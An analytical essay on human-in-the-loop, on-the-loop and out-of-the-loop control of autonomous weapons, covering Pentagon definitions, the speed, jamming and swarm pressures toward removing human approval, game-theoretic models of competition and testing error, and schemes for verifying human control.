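# Competitive pressure to take humans out of the loop in autonomous weapons, and what testing can and cannot show

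## What does it mean for a human to be in, on or out of the loop?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human has selected, even if it guides itself to them. For decades, navies have had guns that can shoot at incoming missiles without waiting for an order, and air forces have had missiles that home in on enemy radars. Software that recognises objects in camera images has since given small, cheap drones some of the same functions.

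Many military officers say they want humans to decide when weapons fire. But forces gain an advantage in war if they act faster than their enemy, keep fighting through jamming (radio interference that cuts the link to an operator or blocks satellite navigation) and field more machines than they have people to operate them. Debates about where this leads usually focus on whether a human stays "in the loop". Officials and scholars use that phrase for quite different arrangements, which are easiest to tell apart by following a single attack from start to finish.

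### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is one use of force against one target. Suppose a crew is flying an armed drone along a road behind enemy lines. The camera picks up a warm shape under some trees, which is detection. Identification means working out whether the shape is a rocket launcher, a farmer's lorry or an ambulance. The decision to attack also depends on who else is nearby, what the rules of engagement allow and whether the target is worth a missile. Then the drone fires. In the last step, assessment, the crew checks whether the missile hit and whether to strike again, and the search resumes.

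A human can act at any of these steps, or before or after them. Before the drone detects anything, a commander chooses the area, the hours and the kinds of target. After the shot, an operator can sometimes call off a weapon in flight, if the link holds and the design allows it.

Software can take over one step of an attack and leave the rest to people. Military planners often use a finer breakdown (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess). Lundgren and Wood (2026) use it in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* to argue that where autonomy occurs in the sequence matters as well as how much there is. They worry much less about software that tracks a vehicle a human has already identified than about software that finds the vehicle and hands the tracking to a human. In the second case, the human starts from a judgment the software has made.

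The three terms describe a human's role in the decision to fire and the firing itself. A human is in the loop when the weapon cannot fire until a human approves that engagement. A human is on the loop when the machine acts by itself while a human watches and can stop it. The weapon then fires if the operator does nothing, whether because they agree or because they aren't paying attention. Humans are out of the loop when no human approves an engagement or can step in before it happens. People still design such a weapon and switch it on in a particular place, but their involvement ends before it finds its target.

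### The Pentagon's definitions

The most widely quoted definitions come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Its glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". The 2012 version had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the deletion does not let software count as the operator. The current wording dates from January 2023, and President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, according to Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

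Under the same directive, a semi-autonomous weapon system should engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group means a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, not a model of tank, however precisely the operator describes it. The system's software may find possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones selected, time the shot and steer the weapon to the target, provided the operator keeps control over which targets are selected.

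The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, describes semi-autonomous weapons as having a human in the loop, supervised weapons as having a human on the loop, and fully autonomous weapons as having a human out of the loop. The match is close but not exact. An operator who selects a formation of ten tanks and releases several munitions against it meets the semi-autonomous definition without approving each engagement separately, but "in the loop", used strictly, requires that separate approval. The Department also counts supervised weapons as autonomous because they can select and engage targets without further input, even though a person can override them.

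The directive requires a weapon's design to leave the people who command and operate it "appropriate levels of human judgment" over when and how it uses force. It does not require a human in the loop or use that phrase. The judgment it requires is human involvement in the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to employ a weapon, though the Congressional Research Service notes that news reports often misread it as manual control. A 2018 US government paper, quoted in the service's primer, explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. On that reading, a commander could satisfy the policy without ever seeing a target, by sending a weapon they understand to a stretch of sea with no civilian traffic, setting a time limit and switching it on.

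Officials sometimes promise more than the directive requires. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but that leaves open which decisions are critical. US targeting doctrine, which reporters reviewed for Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, uses "human in the loop" even more loosely, for systems where "a human initiates actions". Switching on an autonomous weapon arguably meets that description.

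Outside a short list of exempted uses, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this in cases of urgent military need. A purely semi-autonomous weapon needs neither review. A programme office therefore has some reason to care how its weapon is classified, and the correct classification is not always clear.

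### Three hard cases

Suppose a warship's crew selects an enemy vessel and fires a homing missile at it from beyond the horizon. The missile flies toward the vessel's expected position. Near there, its seeker, the sensor in its nose, switches on and locks on to a ship without anyone approving that step. The Department of Defense still classes such missiles as semi-autonomous, provided crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the selected target is in the seeker's view when it switches on.

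This is a sensible answer, but it depends on a probability and on what the crew does, and very little on the hardware. Had the crew fired the same missile into a strait where they only expected enemy ships, the seeker would have selected the target instead of an operator. A semi-autonomous missile may also hit something the human didn't choose, such as a ferry that crosses the seeker's view at the wrong moment. The directive's term for this is an unintended engagement, and it can happen with a human properly in the loop.

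A drone's operator may pick a truck as the target and then lose the radio link as the drone approaches it. The drone flies the rest of the way on terminal guidance, which is software that steers a drone or missile over the last stretch to its target without a link to an operator. A human selected the truck and approved the attack, so the weapon is semi-autonomous and the human was in the loop. But the operator can no longer call off the attack if children come out of a house beside the road. That loss matters, though the crew of the warship may not have been able to call off their attack either.

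If the drone loses sight of the truck, the answer depends on what its software may do next. If the drone can only break off the attack, it remains semi-autonomous. If the software may look for another truck of the same type, it is selecting the target, since a type of vehicle is not a specific target group, and with the link down no human can step in. The drone is then an autonomous weapon with humans out of the loop. The directive's rules for autonomous weapons apply to any drone designed with such a mode, even if its operators rarely use it. The Department also requires that a weapon which cannot complete an engagement in line with its operator's intentions either terminate the engagement or obtain further input, and without a link it can only terminate.

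Jamming can also take a person out of the loop without changing the weapon. An operator who supervises an autonomous weapon over a radio link is on the loop while the link works and out of the loop once it fails. A person's position can change in the middle of an attack because it depends on what they can do at that moment, whereas the directive's classes describe what the weapon's designers intended.

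A sentry gun is harder to classify. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on lethal autonomous weapons, describes one that engages any moving object within a set area once a commander switches it on. The commander can also switch it off, but the entry still considers the human out of the loop because the gun both selects and engages targets. It adds that humans monitor and react far more slowly than the machine, and it treats the difference between being on and out of the loop as one of degree.

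The Department of Defense classes the gun as autonomous whether or not it has a switch. The gun counts as "operator-supervised" only if its design lets operators intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A switch with nobody near it would fail that test, and so, presumably, would one that operators couldn't reach before the gun emptied its magazine. The test is still looser than requiring that operators be able to stop every shot, because intervening after the first burst may be enough. *Warfare* calls an on-the-loop system "semi-autonomous", while the directive classes a supervised gun as autonomous, so two people could agree on every fact about this gun and still disagree about whether it is an autonomous weapon.

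### Why states disagree about the word

Governments have the same problem, with more at stake. Lundgren and Wood sort definitions of autonomous weapons into two groups. Under the "standard" view, which the Pentagon shares with the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself. This includes missile-interception systems, missiles that home on radars, and even landmines (which fit the Pentagon's definition, although its directive excludes mines from its scope). The "demanding" view requires something closer to understanding. British military doctrine of 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and on that basis the Ministry of Defence could state that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Doctrine of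 2022 softened the definition.

Even plain statements of fact depend on which definition is used. The Congressional Research Service writes that lethal autonomous weapons "are not yet in widespread development", whereas Lundgren and Wood write that many classes of autonomous weapon have existed for decades. They can both be right because they define the weapons differently. The Congressional Research Service also reports that about 30 countries have called for a pre-emptive ban, which the US government does not support. A ban using the standard definition would cover air defences that armies already rely on, whereas one using the old British definition would probably have covered nothing that anyone had built, so a government could have signed it without giving up any weapons. States probably noticed this when they chose their definitions.

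Lundgren and Wood dislike the demanding view mainly because it settles the moral argument in advance. Their chief example is Taddeo and Blanchard's 2022 definition, which says an autonomous weapon can change its own internal states and may also be able to change the rules for doing so. International law requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful, and nobody can check a weapon that may rewrite its own program in the field. If that is what "autonomous" means, the only reasonable policy is a ban. The objection works well against definitions that require a weapon to be able to change its own rules. It is less convincing against Taddeo and Blanchard, because their definition makes rule-changing optional and much ordinary software changes its internal states.

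Lundgren and Wood also think the standard view is inadequate as it stands. Read literally, it covers attack dogs, and perhaps a chatbot that chooses which foreign civilians to send propaganda to. They propose to keep its core, limit it to machines, and require anyone using it to add the details relevant to their purpose, such as which functions run without a human and whether the targets are people or objects. This would prevent many misunderstandings, but it would not tell negotiators which combinations of these features to prohibit, and much of the real disagreement seems to be about that.

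In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that international forums had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood report that the group of government experts that meets in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has since agreed on one. It closely follows the American wording, but covers only systems that can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood consider the definition too broad, because falling debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground.

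### Testing, and why it matters more as the human steps back

An operator in the loop can look at a target and refuse to attack it, whereas a commander who switches on an autonomous weapon must judge in advance how it will behave towards targets that nobody has seen yet. Much of the evidence for that judgment comes from tests. The Department of Defense requires verification, which checks that hardware and software meet their specification, and validation, which checks that the result suits its intended use. It also requires developmental testing, while engineers can still change the design, and operational testing, in which the intended users operate the weapon in conditions meant to resemble combat. The system must be tested again after later changes to make sure they have not damaged its safety features.

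Tests can only sample the conditions that testers think of and can stage. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. Recognition software that learned from pictures of clean vehicles in summer may do worse with muddy ones in snow, even if its code has no fault. The directive does not use the term, but it requires officials to verify before fielding that someone is monitoring for changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could contribute to failures. An adaptive adversary observes how a system behaves and deliberately causes such changes to exploit its weaknesses. The Department asks for "sufficient confidence" that its weapons will function as anticipated against such adversaries.

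## Why would a military that values human control give it up?

In July 2017 General Paul Selva, then Vice Chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted a "raucous debate" in the Pentagon about taking humans out of decisions to kill, and said he wanted to keep them in. A year earlier Frank Kendall, who was in charge of buying the Pentagon's weapons, had said that other countries would be less constrained and that the United States would have "a fundamental disadvantage" if it did not follow. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, quotes both men in *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War* (2018).

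Scharre sees two compelling reasons to take a human out of the loop: speed and lost communications. In *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, an interview in Harvard International Review, he distinguishes these from the general benefits of automation. Better aiming software makes a weapon more accurate whether or not a person approves the shot, so it is no reason to drop the approval. His writing on swarms (groups of drones that coordinate with one another) adds a third reason, the limit on how many machines one person can handle.

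These causes remove the human at different points. When time is short, nobody can approve the shot, though someone may still be able to stop the next one. A broken link prevents both approval and supervision. When there are many machines, there are too few people to attend to each one, even if the links work and there is plenty of time.

### Speed

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the waves so that the curve of the Earth hides it from its target's radar. OneSDR's *Radio Horizon Calculator* uses a standard formula for how far away two points can be and still have a clear radio path between them:

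distance in km = 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height), with heights in metres

The factor of 4.12 allows for the atmosphere, which bends radio waves slightly around the Earth; without an atmosphere it would be 3.57. If the ship's radar is 20 metres above the water and the missile flies at 5 metres, the square roots are about 4.5 and 2.2, and the radar can first detect the missile at about 28 km. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in roughly 90 seconds. At 900 metres per second it takes about 30. Doubling the radar's height would give the crew only eight or nine more seconds against the faster missile.

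RANE's *The Supersonic Anti-Ship Missile Threat* (2008) describes a real example of the faster missile, a late Soviet design whose final stage flies at three times the speed of sound, some 20 feet above the sea. It covers the last 10 miles in just over 20 seconds, an average of about 800 metres per second, or 900 if the miles are nautical.

A crew would rarely get the full 30 seconds to decide. Ousborne's *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* described the problem in 1993 in a technical journal of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, which was helping the US Navy plan its defences. Missiles with small radar signatures are harder to spot, especially near a coast, and manufacturers were already advertising missiles that could arrive together, which would give a crew several decisions to make in the same half-minute. The defending missile also needs time to reach its target.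 If it matches the attacker's speed of 900 metres per second and launches ten seconds after the attacker crosses the horizon, the two meet about 9 km from the ship, or less than 5 km if it launches after twenty seconds. Each further second of delay brings the meeting point 450 metres closer, and Ousborne warns that debris from a very close interception can damage the ship.

Ousborne's answer was more automation, with the crew managing the system through "preestablished doctrine" instead of trying to react to each missile. They would decide beforehand what the system may shoot at and in what circumstances. They would no longer approve each shot, but they would still supervise the weapon, because they are on the ship with it and can switch it off. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, therefore takes speed as an argument for putting a human on the loop, as at least 30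 countries already do in some air and missile defences. Speed is a poor argument for taking the human out of the loop altogether.

Speed justifies removing human approval only in some situations. A trained crew may well be able to approve a shot at a single slow missile in ninety seconds, so the same ship could need automatic fire against some threats but not others. Scharre points out that approval often adds little delay when the operator only has to authorise the target and the weapon steers itself. He also thinks the argument from speed fails for weapons that would select people as targets, because attackers on foot cover so little ground in the time an approval takes that the delay hardly matters.

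Another version of the speed argument has no fixed deadline. Virginia Bacay Watson, in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, argues that military advantage is shifting from firepower to the speed of decisions, so the winner is whoever can act coherently before the enemy adapts. As the other steps get faster, human approval takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a force takes an hour to find a rocket launcher, confirm what it is, assign a weapon and get approval, with approval taking five minutes of that hour. If software cuts all the other steps to five minutes in total, approval still takes five minutes, but its share of the delay rises from a twelfth to half.

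The force has already cut an hour to ten minutes with a human in the loop. Removing the approver as well would matter only if the launcher is likely to move in the remaining five minutes. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion piece that favours more autonomy, calls the human "the limitation" but adds that this is not inherently a problem. It restricts its case to decisions where the difference in speed between attack and defence is becoming the deciding factor, which is true of missile defence but probably not of much other military targeting.

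### Lost links

Most drones today need a continuous radio link, which their operators use to fly them, navigate, identify targets and fire. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls this dependence their one critical weakness. Jamming can break the link, and so can hills, distance and the curvature of the Earth.

A drone can lose contact with its operator even without enemy interference, because the horizon blocks the radio signal when the drone flies low. The horizon formula gives a theoretical maximum range of about 47 km for a drone flying at 100 metres, if the operator's antenna stands 2 metres above flat ground and there is no relay. If the drone descends to 5 metres, the limit falls to about 15 km. A drone may therefore lose its link as it descends to attack, when its operator most wants to see what it is about to hit.

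A drone that has lost its communications link can't receive new instructions, so people have to decide before takeoff how it will behave. Scharre sorts the possible rules into three types. Under a fail-safe rule, the drone attacks only targets that a human approved in advance, and protects itself only by non-lethal means such as jamming. A fail-dangerous rule also lets it use limited lethal force in self-defence. A fail-deadly rule lets it look for new targets and attack them. A fail-safe drone is therefore semi-autonomous, a fail-dangerous drone is semi-autonomous when it attacks but autonomous when it defends itself, and a fail-deadly drone is autonomous.

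A force gives up more by choosing the fail-safe rule when its targets can move. An airfield can't, so a commander can approve it days ahead and a drone can reach it without further instructions. But a mobile missile launcher approved at noon may have driven off by one o'clock. The fail-safe drone then has to go home, while the fail-deadly drone can search for the launcher. Scharre's *Foreign Affairs* essay "The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare" suggests that, for this reason, stealth combat drones might one day select air defences and mobile launchers by themselves.

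This is the best case for full autonomy, but it holds only if the aircraft has no crew and no usable link, and nobody could have approved the target beforehand. In 2016 Scharre thought it unclear how necessary such weapons would be, partly because communications in contested areas are seldom all or nothing. Capable militaries have links that resist jamming, although these carry less data over shorter distances. A person in a nearby aircraft could use one to approve targets for uncrewed aircraft flying ahead, since sending one picture and a yes or no takes far less data than piloting by live video. But putting a person in the nearby aircraft gives up some of the safety that uncrewed aircraft offer.

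One could also argue for cutting the link deliberately to keep hackers out. Scharre calls this a strange choice. Malicious software can still get into a weapon during maintenance, and without the link, the military can't recall a weapon that goes wrong.

### More machines than people

Remote control takes many people. CSIS reports that a typical strike in Ukraine takes three to six people for one drone to hit one target, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides on the attack. At that rate, a unit of 600 people can have between 100 and 200 drones attacking at a time, and any more drones it buys will be spares.

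In *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre* (Roght, 2017), Scharre says one person can direct several drones at once, but only a single-digit number if each is controlled individually. He compares this with the leader of an infantry fire team, who can manage three people but not 20. If each operator handles five drones, 100 operators can use 500. To use many more, each operator has to stop giving orders to individual drones and give the whole swarm a task, such as searching a valley. The swarm's software then divides the work. Scharre says the possible size of the swarm becomes "basically limitless" because the operator deals with one group whether it contains 50 drones or 1,000.

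Some experimental evidence supports this. In OFFSET, a four-year programme run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, researchers deployed swarms of up to 250 aerial drones and ground rovers at urban training sites, where buildings block communications. According to a report on the trials republished in Progressive Charlestown's *And how is this a good thing?* (2024), one person could supervise a swarm of about 100. But those swarms were gathering information, a task that does not require a person to approve each action.

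Approval brings the arithmetic back. Suppose a swarm of 100 armed drones finds 100 separate targets, and a human takes 30 seconds to look at each one and decide. One approver needs 50 minutes to get through them. If the drones have fuel for another 20 minutes, the approver reaches 40 targets and the other 60 drones have flown for nothing. The number of approvers a force needs is

approvers = targets × time per approval ÷ time available

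which comes to 2.5 here, so three people would do. Three approvers for 100 drones is a small price next to 100 pilots. If the targets will scatter within two minutes, however, the force needs 25. It could get by with five if each approval took only five seconds, but it is hard to see what anyone would check in five seconds.

Having many vehicles is a reason to automate flying and coordination, but a human can still approve each attack. It becomes a reason to drop that approval only when many targets appear at once and must be attacked quickly. *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) proposed dividing the human work by function, with one person monitoring the condition of the vehicles, another setting goals and a third approving high-risk actions such as the use of force. A military can also save time by approving a whole formation in one decision.

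Jamming makes this division of labour harder to keep. A swarm that takes orders from a central planner needs a lot of bandwidth. If its members instead watch and react to one another, as birds in a flock do, the swarm can carry on when all its radios are useless, but Scharre notes that its actions are harder to predict and therefore to control. It also has no way to request human approval. A military that designs its swarms to survive heavy jamming may therefore remove human control without intending to.

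### Cost, casualties and budgets

Militaries also have weaker motives for giving up human control, such as keeping soldiers alive. In April 2026 the United States lost an F-15E fighter over Iran, and according to CSIS the operation to rescue its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. An uncrewed aircraft would have made the rescue unnecessary. RAND, a research organisation that works for the US military, also describes machines that can operate where it is too hazardous for human combatants. But remotely piloted aircraft keep crews out of danger just as well as autonomous ones do, so a military can protect its aircrews without giving up human control.

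Cost is also a stronger reason to automate the flying than the decision to attack. A force that needs three to six people per drone has to recruit, train and pay them, and automating the flying saves most of that money. Removing the person who approves the attack comes last and saves the least. NSCAI, the US government's commission on AI and national security, gave a more appealing reason, that well-designed and properly tested systems could reduce accidental engagements and civilian deaths. That may be right, but it is again an argument for better software, which an operator in the loop can use too.

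The effect of procurement politics is harder to judge. Scharre told the Harvard International Review that a recent defence secretary had called AI his top technology priority while the Pentagon's money went to the F-35 fighter. Funding has since begun to shift. CSIS reports that the Pentagon set up its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million, and that the budget request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion. In April 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that a new command for autonomous warfare would follow shortly.

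A command with its own budget gives officers careers that depend on autonomy, so they would probably argue for more of it. This is an inference about how bureaucracies behave, and the budget figures don't establish it. The requested money may not be appropriated, and any drones it buys may depend on their operators as much as current ones do.

### Why officers hold on to the decision

The main worry is how much damage a weapon can do when it is wrong, which Scharre measures from the moment it starts to fail until a human corrects it. A semi-autonomous weapon stops after each engagement and waits, so a fault usually causes at most one bad attack, provided the operator is paying attention. If a faulty autonomous weapon fires every ten seconds and its supervisor needs a minute to understand what is happening, it will make about six bad attacks. Without a supervisor, it may keep firing until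 it runs out of ammunition. Every other weapon with the same software may share the fault, whereas soldiers tend to make different mistakes.

Scharre particularly fears mass fratricide, in which many weapons turn on friendly forces because of an error, a hack or an enemy who has learned how to provoke them. He also explains that even a small risk at each encounter can add up to many attacks. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, put the possible encounters between the Patriot air-defence system and friendly forces in the millions. If the chance of attacking a friendly force were one in 10,000 at each encounter, two million encounters would mean 200 attacks on one's own side. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* adds overconfident operators and test procedures that cannot properly evaluate AI, two risks it describes as commonly overlooked.

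Commanders also want subordinates who understand what an order is for. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Scharre gives the example of troops told that they may use force to defend themselves but mustn't start a war. The order is deliberately vague because the commander trusts people on the spot to work out what it means. Scharre doubts that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way, though he allows that they might. This matters most in a crisis between major powers, where one mistaken shot could do more harm than losing a skirmish.

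According to Scharre's 2018 slides, the laws of war place obligations on people, and a human must determine whether an attack is lawful. A commander can do this before switching on an autonomous weapon, but the less they know about what the weapon will encounter, the harder it is to do honestly. Selva raised the moral concern in 2016, saying that the military spends much time asking whether its tools "absolve humans of the decision to inflict violence", and called this a line it would not cross. A force that removes the legal reviews and layers of command Watson describes in order to act faster also loses the checks they provide.

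Even people who want stricter rules accept that the pressures are real. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) acknowledges that autonomy is valuable for processing data, speeding up command decisions and fighting without communications. The group still asks Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal engagements, arguing that military effectiveness requires one.

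### Scharre's push and pull

Scharre told 80,000 Hours that militaries will face "strong competitive pressures" to take humans out of the loop in at least some situations. He also said that senior American officers strongly believe humans should stay in control. He attributes this partly to healthy scepticism about machines that sometimes get things wrong, and partly to the ordinary conservatism of armed forces, such as the cavalry's lack of enthusiasm for tanks. He thinks the "ultimate arbiter" is what works on the battlefield. Machines already act too fast for people in missile defence, and he expects this to spread to other areas of warfare over several decades, possibly until humans can only watch and adjust the general instructions.

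He doesn't treat this as fixed, because militaries can choose how they use a technology. In his reading of history, the side that finds the best way to use a new weapon does better than the side that gets it first. He also thinks there is probably value in keeping humans in control of warfare even if AI becomes better at the thinking involved. In his 2016 report, he preferred to combine humans and automation wherever possible, with automation doing the precise and rapid work and a human able to exercise judgment and stop it.

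Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, raised the hardest question for this position in 2016, when he asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made worse decisions than humans but made them faster. The answer seems to depend on how much harm a wrong decision does compared with a late one. A ship that takes 40 seconds to reach the perfect decision about a missile 30 seconds away is worse off than one with a mediocre machine that decides in time. But an air force choosing which building to bomb gains nothing by hitting the wrong one sooner, and an enemy that bombs the wrong buildings quickly wastes its bombs. Work's concern applies much more strongly to the first situation than to the second, though the term "competitive pressure" tends to be used for both.

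A military at peace also can't rely on the battlefield to show which weapons work. Scharre himself says that armed forces never really know what will work until they fight. Until then they have to buy weapons based on a guess about the next war, and much of that guess concerns what the other side is building. When Kendall warned of a fundamental disadvantage, he was predicting what other countries would do, and Selva was arguing for restraint without knowing whether those countries would show it.

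## Does one side's choice force the other side's?

Robert Work raised his question at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, on 2 May 2016. He imagined competitors who "go to Terminators" that make decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, calls this a classic security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe.

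Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016) reports that Work used the same appearance to promote computers that help people decide, and crewed and uncrewed machines that fight together. A month earlier he had said that the United States "will not delegate lethal authority for a machine to make a decision", except where events move too fast for humans to react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. But Sauer's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (2016) also quotes what he said next, that a competitor might be "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and that the Pentagon hadn't fully worked out what it would do then. His commitment to human control seems to have been sincere, but it depended partly on what other countries did.

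### A game with four outcomes

The problem can be modeled as a game between two rival states, each deciding whether to keep or remove the human who approves every engagement. A state gains g if it is faster than its rival and loses l if it is slower. If it removes the human, it also loses e from the machines' errors. If both keep their humans, each scores 0. If only one removes them, it scores g − e and the other scores −l. If both remove them, neither is faster, and each scores −e.

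When its rival keeps humans in the loop, a state does better to remove its own if g is larger than e. When the rival has already removed them, the state does better to remove its own if l is larger than e. Work was asking about the second case, so his answer depends on l and e, not on g.

The table gives one side's score in three cases. The numbers are invented.

| | g = 5, l = 5, e = 3 | g = 2, l = 6, e = 3 | g = 5, l = 5, e = 7 |
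|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep humans | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this side removes them | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Only the rival removes them | −5 | −6 | −5 |
| Both remove them | −3 | −3 | −7 |

With g and l at 5 and e at 3, removing humans from the loop is the better choice whatever the rival does. It scores 2 instead of 0 if the rival keeps humans in the loop, and −3 instead of −5 if the rival removes them. Both sides therefore remove them and get −3, although both would get 0 if they kept them. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Even a state that fully trusted its rival's promise to keep humans in the loop would do better by breaking its own.

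With g at 2, l at 6 and e at 3, a state that expects its rival to keep humans in the loop will keep its own, since 0 is better than −1. A state that expects its rival to remove them will remove its own too, since −3 is better than −6. This is an assurance game, which can settle with both states keeping humans in the loop or both removing them. Both states prefer the outcome in which both keep them.

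How sure does each state need to be? Let p be the probability that the rival keeps its humans. Keeping one's own then scores −6(1 − p) on average, and removing them scores 2p − 3. Keeping is better once p is above 3/4. For any assurance game of this form the threshold is

p = (l − e) ÷ (l − g)

A government that thinks its rival is 70 per cent likely to keep humans in the loop will take its own humans out even though it would rather not, and so will a rival that reasons the same way.

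With g and l at 5 and e at 7, a state does worse by removing its humans, whatever its rival does. It scores −2 instead of 0 if the rival keeps its humans, and −7 instead of −5 if the rival has removed them. So the state is better off keeping its humans even when its rival's greater speed makes it lose 5.

(There is a fourth possibility, in which g is larger than e but l is smaller. One side then removes its humans and the other puts up with it.)

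So one side's choice forces the other's only if being slower does more harm than the errors would. Work's phrase "even if they're bad" matters here because bad decisions raise e for the side whose machines make them. They probably also lower l for the side that faces them, because wasted attacks do it less harm. If the machines' decisions are bad enough, the right response is not to adopt such machines.

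*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the same distinction to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that such a race is an assurance game (which it calls a "trust dilemma"), because the dangers are so great that a state would rather cooperate if its rival did, and that people mistake the race for a prisoner's dilemma. The argument doesn't automatically apply to weapons. A ship's gun that shoots at missiles over open water may have a fairly small e, and nobody thinks it threatens the survival of the state that owns it.

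### If the tests are wrong

Militaries can't observe e before a war, so they estimate it from tests. Breaking Defense (2017) quotes Work praising operational testing, in which "you convince yourself that the machines will do exactly what you expect them to".

Suppose g and l are 5 and e is 7, but both sides conclude from tests without a real enemy that e is 3. They then believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and competitive pressure leads both to remove their humans. Each expects −3 but gets −7. If they had known the true figure, both would have kept their humans and scored 0, without a treaty or trust in each other.

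It should also be easier to undo. In a real prisoner's dilemma, a state's payoff drops from −3 to −5 if it alone restores its human operators, so it won't. Here its payoff would rise from −7 to −5, and its rival would then do best to restore its own operators too. Accurate information would be enough to make both sides restore their operators, but it may arrive only once a war has started, when neither side can quickly find and train the operators it gave up years before.

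A well-informed state also suffers from its rival's mistake. If only the rival mistakenly believes e is 3, the rival removes its humans and scores −2, while the well-informed state keeps its own and scores −5. The well-informed state would gain 5 by persuading its rival of the truth, so it has a selfish reason to share evidence of failures with an enemy. NSCAI recommended something similar when it urged the United States to stress, to Russia and China among others, the need for rigorous testing and the risk that unsafe systems could escalate a conflict by accident. But a rival may take the warning for a trick to slow it down.

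### Why assurance is hard to get

In the assurance game above, each state needs to be at least 75 per cent sure of the other's restraint. But inspecting a drone from the outside reveals very little about who approves its shots. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, explains that the same aircraft could attack under remote control or autonomously, with only its software differing. Sauer describes full autonomy as eventually a matter of flipping a software switch. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task in this respect because, as Lawfare points out, enriching uranium requires rows of centrifuges.

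Inspectors could ask to read the software, but armed forces would find that far too intrusive. Even if they allowed it and the software passed, they could upload a different version soon after the inspectors left. ICRAC's *Working Paper #2* (2018), from a group of academics who campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons, calls it "virtually impossible" to verify that no autonomous option exists.

Altmann and his colleague Mark Gubrud propose checking each attack afterwards instead. The control station would record what the operator saw, the commands, the identities of the operator and commander, and video of the operator's hands on the controls. The drone would record when it fired. Software would turn each record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single bit of the record. Nobody could reconstruct the record from its hash. Right after the shot, the station would send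 its hash to the drone over the radio link, as evidence that the link was working.

An international inspectorate would collect the codes but leave the records with the state that made them. Months later, when the details could no longer help an enemy, it would ask for the records of some attacks, recompute the codes and check whether they matched. It could choose attacks at random or because they looked suspicious, for example if a reaction was too quick for a person or a swarm split into more groups than any plausible number of operators could control.

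The technology is ordinary and, according to Altmann, cheap. The scheme would make it hard to fake an approval after an attack. But it can only check attacks that have happened, and states decide what to build in peacetime, when there are no attacks to check. Observers at military exercises would help a little, though a state could leave the autonomous mode switched off while they watched. Jamming is also a problem, because a drone that lost its link after the operator had chosen the target couldn't receive the code that is supposed to prove human control.

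A record that somebody pressed a button also doesn't show how much they understood. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, complain that "human-in-the-loop" increasingly means a person who presses "go" with little idea of what the system is doing or why. Two states could both pass inspection with such operators, and each could still suspect the other of having given up human control.

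Slow detection also weakens restraint in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two sides play the game every year, and each keeps humans in the loop until it detects that the other has removed them, after which neither side uses them again. A side that cheats scores 2 a year until its rival notices and −3 a year from then on. If the rival notices within a year, restraint is the better policy for a government that gives each year at least 40 per cent of the weight it gives the year before. If noticing takes five years, that threshold rises to about 83 per cent. A government that expects to lose the next election or a war may not be that patient.

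Stock exchanges have a regulator who can halt trading for everyone at once, but states would have to organise any such restraint themselves. Scharre suggests that they send "costly signals", such as spending money on safety research and testing facilities, which a state that didn't care about safety would be unlikely to do. Such spending would be good evidence that a state wants a low e, but weaker evidence that it means to keep humans in the loop, because a state that planned to remove them would need good tests even more.

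### Is it an arms race?

In 2015, prominent AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that an arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. Axios' *Avoiding the AI weapons race* reports that PAX, a Dutch organisation that lobbies companies not to make lethal AI, later saw "clear signs of the start of an AI arms race".

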